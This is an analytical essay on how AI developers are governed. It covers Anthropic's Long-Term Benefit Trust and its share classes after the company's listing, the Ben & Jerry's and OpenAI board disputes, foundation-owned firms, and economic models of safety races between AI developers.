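Unlike OpenAI, whose nonprofit existed before the business it now controls, Anthropic began as a business, so its founders had to create an overseer and give it power over their own board. They announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explained its design that year. The three had helped to draft it as the company's outside lawyers, so they knew the terms well but were hardly neutral about the merits.

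Anthropic's founders say they thought that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that few laws or norms restrained the companies developing it. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially. They wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors make money.

### The design in 2023

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue the trustees for misusing its property. Anthropic's trust has none because it is a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than particular people. Delaware law lets the trust's founding document name someone else to enforce it, and this document gives the company and its larger long-term stockholders the right to sue the trustees. The company may have little reason to sue, since the trustees now choose most of its board.

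The trust's purpose is similar to the company's. Trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Like the directors, they have to balance these aims, so a trustee who considered only safety would be misunderstanding the role.

The trustees' power came from a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T. At first it let them elect one of the company's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised certain amounts of money. Anthropic promised the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for its recent investors. Class T also gave the trustees advance notice of some important board decisions, but not a veto over them.

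The trust was to have five voting trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, they would lose no money if the company gave up a profitable launch. Anthropic chose the original trustees, and sitting trustees then chose new colleagues and successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Trustees served one-year terms, so their colleagues could decline to reappoint one who performed badly.

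The trustees could ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company could refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

The agreement also allowed for changes to the trust, and there were three ways to make a major one:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
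- The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could impose it without the trustees' consent.

A supermajority of stockholders could terminate the arrangement on its own, a right Morley and colleagues called a failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow over time, so that stockholders could easily undo the experiment in its early years but less easily once the technology was more powerful.

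### Doubts in 2024 and the wait for a majority

In 2024, several people who followed AI safety argued online that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the size of the shareholder supermajority needed to cancel the trustees' powers. If Amazon and Google, its largest outside investors, could reach that supermajority with a few allies, they could cancel those powers as soon as the trustees made an expensive decision. Knowing this, the trustees might never make such a decision.

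Critics also worried that an activist investor might buy enough stock to reach the threshold, replace the managers with people who cared only about profit, and then sell at a higher price, much like the bidder in Hart and Zingales's example. One proposed remedy was to give each stockholder votes equal to the square root of their shares, so that someone with a million shares would have 1,000 votes and someone with 100 shares would have 10. However, a large investor could get round this rule by splitting its shares among many accounts.

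The trust was also slow to use its power. It chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and its second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given trust-appointed directors a majority. This fulfilled the four-year promise more than a year early, but by then Anthropic had released several generations of models under a board that the trust did not control. Kreps left a month later, which left trust-appointed directors with three of the six occupied seats, no longer a majority.

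The trustees changed too. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, was one of the original five. In October 2026, according to Lichtenberg, there were four trustees and a vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
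- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, who joined that month

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a fair description of these four trustees. Their limited AI safety expertise matters less than it would on a committee that tested models, because their main job is to choose directors. They would still have to recognise when a director had misjudged a dangerous test result. Tallarita suspected that the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman had the opposite problem, too many AI experts.

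### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026, sold shares at $83 each and began trading on November 19. The public offering raised about $81 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. After the sale of some extra shares, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading.

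The company now has five classes of common stock. Financial Express sets out their rights from the amended prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote per share, but 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
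| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who are a majority of the board | No |

Class N stock addresses part of the 2024 criticism. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4%, but neither can use those shares in a general vote. They could still sell the shares to someone who would vote them, because Class N stock generally converts to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it.

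Suppliers without votes can still have power over Anthropic, as Microsoft did over OpenAI in 2023. Five of the seven private buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. The company has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Zinner points out that holding these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

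Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share adjusts so that the share always makes up 50.1% of the general vote. If there were 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, it would carry about 11.04 billion.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore needs the support of at least three of the other six. If there is no majority, the share's votes normally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

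Class F shares let the founders give away most of their stock without losing control. Each founder held about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give 80% of that equity to charitable causes. Before the listing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's stake at only about 2% of the company. But founders who plan to give their money away may still want more of it to give, as the OpenAI Foundation may.

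Class F also makes a hostile takeover very difficult. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote. In an ordinary corporation, a high enough offer can pressure directors to sell even if they distrust the buyer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Twitter's directors faced this problem when Elon Musk bid for the company, and that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid it. Anthropic has such a charter in addition to Class F.

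This protection reduces ordinary investors' influence. The prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. It also says that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders, and that no public company offers a direct precedent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

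### How the seven directors could vote

The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own. The Class F and Class A stockholders elect another three, so a majority of the founders can fill those seats. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of the three.

The trust and the board's nominating committee share control of the seventh seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates this director, but that nobody can appoint or remove the director without the committee's consent. The founders are expected to control the committee. Reports that the trust elects four directors include this seat.

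Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its directors. Reuters reported that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to help decide whom the trust may appoint to the seventh seat.

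Suppose the trust's three directors propose to postpone a launch for three months, and the founders' three oppose them.

| The seventh seat | Votes for and against the delay | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its director supports the delay | 4–3 | The board postpones the launch |
| Its director opposes the delay | 3–4 | The motion fails |
| Nobody holds it, because the committee refused consent | 3–3 | The motion fails |

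Under Delaware's normal rule, a motion needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, so with the seventh seat empty, a 3–3 tie would defeat it. A tie would therefore stop the launch if managers needed the board's approval. If they could launch the model without asking the board, the launch would go ahead, because a motion to block it would fail.

If the committee refused a nominee, the trust could nominate someone else, and the committee could refuse again. Head Topics mentions no deadline for agreement and no way to break a deadlock. Both sides would have some reason to compromise, because neither could count on winning a board vote while the seat was empty.

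If somebody already held the seat, however, a refusal would leave that director in office, because Delaware directors normally stay until their successors take over. If a director the committee had approved later began to side with the founders on every launch, the trust could not remove him without the committee's consent. If he sided with the trust instead, the founders could not use their general votes to choose his replacement, because the trust holds the right to nominate for that seat. A director acceptable to both sides could therefore be fairly independent of each once in office.

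NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, because it can only elect and remove directors. If the founders' three directors all supported him, the trust would need the votes of its own three directors and the seventh director to dismiss him. Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman in 2023, whereas Anthropic's trustees could be sure of only three votes out of seven.

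Acting through directors also takes time. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If they learned on Monday that the company planned to release a dangerous model on Friday, they could stop it only by persuading or replacing directors and getting a board vote before then.

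Some of that work could fall to the board's safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has useful experience in an industry that must test its products before selling them. But the committee is part of the company's board, which can normally overrule it, whereas OpenAI's equivalent belongs to the nonprofit parent.

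### How founders and stockholders could dissolve the trust

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that dissolving the trust now requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of stockholders with voting rights. NPR does not say whether the founders' own 50.1% counts towards that majority. If it does, the founders could dissolve the trust without any other stockholder's support.

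If the 50.1% counts in the stockholder vote, seven founders who agreed to dissolve the trust could use the Class F share to approve their own decision, even if every other stockholder voted against it. The only protection would be that all seven have to agree.

If it does not count, the founders would need votes from employees and outside investors. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the founders, including some options and other rights, or about a tenth of all Anthropic's stock. Non-voting Class N shares make up at least a third of the total, so the founders have very roughly 15% of the Class A votes and would need about 35% more.

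The Class F share votes on matters submitted to stockholders generally, which suggests that it would count in a vote on dissolution. But Libnanews notes that Class T has its own conditions for amendment, so the general rule may not apply. Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust "with the employees", which suggests that the founders' share is not enough on its own. Popular AI reports that the employees' Class E shares vote on specified protections. Neither account states how the votes on dissolution would be counted.

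Requiring unanimity protects the trust more than it may seem to. If each of the seven founders had an independent 20% chance of refusing to dissolve it, all seven would agree only about 21% of the time. The actual chance of agreement would be higher because they have worked together for years and would influence one another. The protection would also weaken if the rule counted only current members of Founder LLC, because a founder who resigned in protest would make it easier for the others to dissolve the trust.

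This power differs from the termination right in the 2023 design, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders override the trustees even if the founders objected. Under the rule NPR describes, investors can do nothing unless all seven founders agree, but if the founders agree, they need only a majority. The trust is therefore less vulnerable to outside investors than it was in 2023, but it may be more vulnerable to the founders.

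### Three judgements of the new structure

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied Anthropic's structure, thinks the changes before the listing "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed, DT Next reported. He pointed to the committee that can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. The trust still chooses three directors alone, and nobody can fill the seventh seat against its wishes.

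How much that change matters depends on the dispute. If outside investors demanded a faster launch, it would hardly matter, because they could not elect a single director without the founders' support. If the founders wanted the launch, the trust could no longer be sure of a majority on the board. The trust is most useful when the people running the company are wrong about a risk, and the change weakens it most in those cases.

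Roberto Tallarita, who applied the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI in 2023, is more worried about an alliance between founders and staff. He told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months, the two groups could join forces against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". He expects the share price to add to the pressure, because it will fall when a safety decision hurts profits.

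NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. That averages well over $10 million each, even if the total includes the founders' shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. This wealth could make staff more eager to protect the share price, but many could also afford to resign over a decision they thought reckless. Tallarita describes what the rules permit, and no public dispute between the founders and the trust has yet shown how the staff would respond.

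Anthropic presents the founders' power as a protection for the mission. In its filing, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that a system was safe, and said the company would not give in to business or political pressure. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, also expects the company to choose safety over money. Investment managers called him many times before the listing, but few asked about governance.

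Mowshowitz was more sceptical of the same filing. He thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that the company did not intend to slow down alone. Glenn Davis, who directs the Council of Institutional Investors, a group representing pension funds, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". Anthropic's assurance and Davis's complaint both rest on the fact that the founders need not do what investors want. The founders can therefore give outsiders' losses more weight than the market would, but ordinary stockholders cannot outvote them if they use that freedom badly.

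### After the founders

If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' Class F share without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

The Class A stockholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors that the trust does not elect. Directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A stock might therefore need several annual meetings to fill all the stockholders' seats, and the trust's directors would still hold a majority.

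The trust's share does not expire, and the trust's relative power would grow as the founders left. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The founders would no longer control the other board seats, so they would probably lose control of the nominating committee too. The trustees then in power would have been chosen by earlier trustees, perhaps decades after the company picked the original five.

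The filing also addresses the possibility that Class T could pass to another holder. Reuters reports that even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. If such a holder chose the directors, however, outsiders' only remaining protection would be the balancing duty that applies to every Delaware public benefit corporation.

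## Whether independent guardians do too little or too much

Trustees chosen by nobody outside the trust may one day control most of Anthropic's board, and it is unclear who could remove them if they made mistakes or neglected their job. But if investors could easily dismiss the trustees, the trustees would have reason to give way whenever a precaution became expensive, and would be of little use to outsiders. This dilemma is part of the case against governance.

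### Why a guardian might do nothing

Most critics expect guardians to do too little. An ordinary company can reward its directors with shares that gain value when they do well, but nobody can pay guardians according to how much they benefit humanity. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, which removes a temptation to favour profit but doesn't give them a reason to work hard for anyone else. They also learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they are supposed to check. Founders, investors and staff with shares can press them to allow a launch, while the people it might harm don't know that a decision is pending.

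A guardian also risks its reputation by acting. In the invented example, a developer can spend $2 billion to cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the guardian says nothing, there is a 98% chance that no disaster happens and its silence looks sensible. If it insists on the spending, the developer is out $2 billion and the guardian can never show that the money prevented anything.

Independent guardians sometimes intervene. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for delays and got them. But a guardian needs unusual conviction to intervene often.

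### The opposite worry

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals". An agent normally acts for a principal who can replace him, but these guardians choose their own successors and decide how much profit to give up for the mission.

The worst outcome, in their view, is "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians intended. They count only three companies that have combined outside investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think double trouble has occurred at the first two. Companies such as Patagonia and Bosch don't count because they have no outside investors to override. Fried has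 been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper discusses.

### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2026

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice-cream company in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for supporting progressive causes. They listed it in 1984 and kept control through dual-class shares. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company.

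To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share power. It would appoint the chief executive, who would run finance and operations, while an 11-member board would have primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever filled two of the board seats, and the other nine went to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of their own group. The independent directors could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity, but they could not give orders to staff, who all reported to the chief executive.

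Unilever and the independent directors kept their disputes private for two decades. The directors say that in 2008 they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because they thought the closure would devastate the local economy. If they are right, self-appointed guardians were protecting people outside the company years before the public had heard of them.

The public conflict was about Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territories that Israel captured in 1967. Campaigners began pressing the board to end those sales around 2014. In July 2021, under its chair, Anuradha Mittal, the board decided over Unilever's objections not to renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Zinger could not stop supplying only the territories, because Israeli law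 forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location. The company announced that selling ice cream in the territories was inconsistent with its values. Its chief executive added a sentence promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the board publicly disowned.

At least six US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period that summer, and its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement the following year.

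The directors were probably not responsible for all of this. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the press report that Fried and Reiter cite for the drop in its share price attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. The headline of the report they cite for Jope's retirement mentions an activist investor and a failed deal with the drug company GSK, but not ice cream.

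In June 2022, Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. His license had six months left, but the settlement let him sell the ice cream indefinitely.

The independent directors sued the following month. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2023 it also promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The directors did not stop the sales, but they won promises worth about $25 million. They sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken those promises and suppressed the company's political statements.

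Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum retroactively imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors, which removed Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, only two directors remained, both linked to the corporate owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

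The former directors asked a federal court in New York to intervene. In April 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel refused them an emergency order but said Unilever had probably breached the merger agreement, according to benjerry1, a newsletter that campaigns for the directors. In August he dismissed most of the case. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he read the merger agreement as giving the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules for directors and sue in their own names over missed payments. Cohen wants to buy the brand back, but Magnum has repeatedly ruled that out, according to RetailDetail's *Un juge rejette la plupart des plaintes déposées par Ben & Jerry’s*.

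### What the Ben & Jerry's case is evidence of

Fried and Reiter wrote before the August ruling and described the Ben & Jerry's directors as fully insulated, meaning that investors had no way to remove them. That now looks doubtful, because an owner rewrote the bylaws, the directors were gone within weeks, and they may have no remedy. Fried and Reiter anticipated part of this objection and replied that the legality of the move was in dispute, and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. That is true, but it makes Ben & Jerry's as much a case of guardians with badly defined powers as of guardians whom nobody could remove.

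The directors' mission was badly defined too. Fried and Reiter argue that boycotting Israeli settlements fell outside the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainable farming, and that the company's articles required the mission to be nonpartisan. But the same articles refer to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", so the directors could plausibly argue that the boycott fit the mission. Guardians at an AI company would have at least as much room to argue about what benefits humanity.

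Guardians exist to make investors give up some profit, so the investors' losses do not show that the guardians failed. Fried and Reiter agree that if the directors had cost Unilever money but advanced their mission, one could say the arrangement had worked. A fall in share price is also not an equal loss to society, because customers who boycotted Ben & Jerry's could buy another company's ice cream, and that company gained some of what Unilever lost. Some investors see the guardians as an asset. A group of Magnum shareholders has asked how the company will preserve the board's independence, arguing that the conflict could damage the brand's value, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

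The stronger half of the argument is that the directors got the opposite of what they wanted, which is true of the sales in Israel. But this happened because they had too little power to stop Unilever from handing the business to Zinger. If they had been able to block the transfer, the licence would have expired and they would have got their way, possibly at a higher cost to Unilever. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

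### OpenAI as a second case

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 fits the same pattern. The directors put the investors' whole stake at risk, and one of them told an executive that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Altman returned and most of the directors left. Safety-minded executives such as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later quit to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

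Altman's dismissal may have achieved the opposite of what the directors wanted, but the evidence is thinner than at Ben & Jerry's. Investors lost nothing in the end, because the share sale that the dismissal had threatened went ahead three months later at a far higher valuation than the year before. The directors said they acted because they could not rely on what Altman told them, not to block a particular product, so it is harder to say what the opposite of their aim would be. Nobody knows how careful OpenAI would have been if they had not dismissed him. And when safety-minded researchers leave for a new company, OpenAI may become less safe even if the industry as a whole does not.

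Critics who expect guardians to do too little also cite this episode, because the directors lacked the power to keep the staff. The board acted boldly but could not carry out its decision, so both readings are possible.

Two failures out of two are also weak evidence that such boards usually fail. If only 30% of them ever failed, two picked at random would both fail 9% of the time. These two were not picked at random, since Fried and Reiter named the risk after the first company to suffer it. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society on balance. They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will cause another crisis soon. They worry more about the distant future, because nobody in 2000 could have guessed what the successors of Ben & Jerry's quiet directors would do in 2021.

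### Companies that foundations own

Self-appointed boards have controlled businesses for much longer in northern Europe, especially in Denmark. Carlsbergfondet explains that once a founder gives a company to a foundation, descendants can't inherit it or divide it up. The board has a legal duty to pursue the foundation's purpose, which often combines the company's long-term development with charitable grants. Foundations of this kind own or control Carlsberg, Bosch and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Thomsen and Kavadis's *Enterprise Foundations* surveys the law and research on these foundations.

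Foundation-owned companies are a puzzle for the theory of corporate governance, which is largely about how owners stop managers from wasting money. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) tried to explain why so many of these companies have prospered for so long under boards that appoint themselves. They compared Danish foundation-owned companies and found that those with more distance between the foundation and the company's management performed better financially. They argue that distance helps a foundation's board judge the business as an ordinary owner would. OpenAI has chosen to have less distance, with most of the Foundation's directors also sitting on the company's board.

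In separate research, Thomsen and co-authors found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than companies with other owners. They also score higher on an index of long-term thinking in finance, investment and employment. They may survive longer partly because founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already doing well, and partly because a foundation that refuses to sell keeps a company in existence when other owners would have merged it into a rival. Replacing managers less often could be a sign of patience or of a board that tolerates poor managers.

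The evidence on profits is mixed. German foundation-owned companies have done slightly worse financially than comparable companies and have employed more people for their size. But a study of 28 countries, described in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, found that foundation-owned companies remained financially competitive. This counts against standard economic theory's prediction that companies under self-appointed boards will perform poorly.

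Research on foundation-owned companies gives good reason to think that foundations keep control stable, but only weak reason to think that they make companies less harmful to outsiders. Block (2020) observes that this research has concentrated on accounting performance. Other work looks at lenders, including a study of 411 listed companies, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024), that tested whether foundation control reduces credit risk. The closest evidence about outsiders comes from the 28-country study, in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. Dammann found no such advantage for listed public benefit corporations. These ratings are weak evidence, however, and part of the score is for governance, which may have nothing to do with harm.

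These foundations also differ from the OpenAI Foundation in purpose. Thomsen notes that they typically combine business with philanthropy but put the business first. Fried and Reiter make the same point about Novo Nordisk's foundation, which needs the company's dividends to pay for medical research, and about the American trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey and funds a school. If such a company loses money, its foundation has less to give away, and the foundation's directors can see the problem in the accounts. The OpenAI Foundation also gains when its company does, but its mission may require it to stop a profitable product, and its directors could not use any annual figure to check whether they had been right.

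### What a removable guardian can still do

A guardian that investors can remove still has some influence, so the dilemma is not strict. To remove it, investors have to organise a vote and may face lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of staff who believed in the mission. They will tolerate the guardian as long as its decisions hurt them less than removing it would.

Suppose that the developer in the invented example expects an $11 billion profit from its model before paying for safety work or damages, and that this profit is the model's only benefit.

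| $ billion | Investors' expected gain | Society's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release without the safety work | 9 | −9 |
| Release with the safety work | 8 | −1 |
| Cancel the release | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that removing the guardian would cost investors $3 billion. They would accept the safety work, which loses them $1 billion, but would remove the guardian if it canceled the release, which would lose them $9 billion. The guardian therefore cannot secure the best decision for society, but it still prevents $8 billion of the $9 billion expected loss. This result depends on a cheap precaution being available. If the safety work cost $5 billion, it would leave investors $4 billion worse off, and they would remove the guardian.

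Fried and Reiter are more optimistic about removable guardians. They thought investors would be unlikely to use Anthropic's 2023 rule, which let a supermajority of stockholders override the trustees, if humanity were at risk, because investors might share the trustees' alarm or fear public criticism and government intervention. That works when the danger is obvious to everyone. But a guardian is most valuable when it sees a danger that investors don't, and then they would think it unreasonable and remove it. Anthropic's founders, whose agreement is now necessary to dissolve the trust, would do the same if they didn't see the danger.

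A termination right also corrects only one kind of error. Investors have a reason to remove a guardian that costs them too much, but not one that approves every launch without reading the test results. Only someone with no money at stake is likely to object to that. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes how governments in northern Europe supervise foundations. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can play a similar role at OpenAI, though Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, means or political influence to do it well. Under the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust, the trustees supervise one another.

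## Competition between developers and the limits of one company's restraint

Even a guardian that nobody can remove and that never misjudges a risk controls only one company. If the guardian holds back a dangerous model, customers may get something just as dangerous from a competitor.

### When rivals replace the harm

In the invented example, $2 billion of safety work saves the developer $1 billion in expected payments and spares outsiders $9 billion of expected harm. Suppose the work also delays the launch, and some customers turn to rivals whose models are just as risky. Part of the harm that the developer avoids then happens anyway. If r is the share that rivals replace, the work is worth

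1 + 9λ(1 − r)

billion dollars to the developer, and the board approves it only if this comes to at least 2. The first $1 billion doesn't shrink, because the developer does not pay for its rivals' accidents.

| Share of the harm that rivals replace (r) | Harm outsiders are really spared ($ billion) | λ the board needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
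| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.11 |

In the last row, even a board that gives outsiders' losses the same weight as the company's own rejects the work, because the company would be spending $2 billion to prevent $1.9 billion of losses.

If every developer did the work at once, customers could not switch to a rival that skipped it, and r would be zero. Suppose five developers each have a λ of 0.2 and face an r of 0.8. Each values the work at $1.36 billion when acting alone and refuses it, but would value it at $2.8 billion and agree to do it if the five could bind one another.

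Competition is a different problem from a lack of good will. A board that cares only about profit would refuse even the joint agreement, since the work still saves it only $1 billion. Appointing more conscientious directors would help there. It would not help a board that already cares about outsiders, which would sign the agreement but needs a way to bind its rivals.

Outsiders cannot tell the two boards apart, though, until somebody offers them an agreement. Nobody can measure r in advance, and a board that only wants the profit has an incentive to claim that r is high.

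The value of r also depends on the precaution. If a developer stops its own agents from breaking into other people's servers during tests, rivals' agents don't break into more servers as a result, so r is close to zero. r is highest when a company withholds a model that others are about to sell. Competition is therefore a much better excuse for launching a model than for testing it carelessly.

### The race to be first

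*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, where being first is very valuable. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

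A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has added to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

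s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skipping precautions is then less likely to decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's is known |
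| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is generally more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because the leading team then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

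The percentages are illustrations, since the model leaves out most of the AI industry. It assumes that one team takes the whole prize, every precaution slows a team down, each team chooses its safety level once, and there are no laws or agreements. Real developers release new models every few months and share the market, and a developer that is behind can still cause a disaster. But the teams in the model cut corners even though a disaster is the worst outcome for them too. Good intentions don't necessarily help. A team that thinks its rivals are reckless, or fears what a dictatorship would do with the technology, has high enmity however much it cares about outsiders.

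### Models in which firms can slow down

When a race lasts for years, firms can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to maximum speed. Both firms risk disaster when capability exceeds a safety threshold, which represents alignment research or the readiness of institutions and rises at a steady rate.

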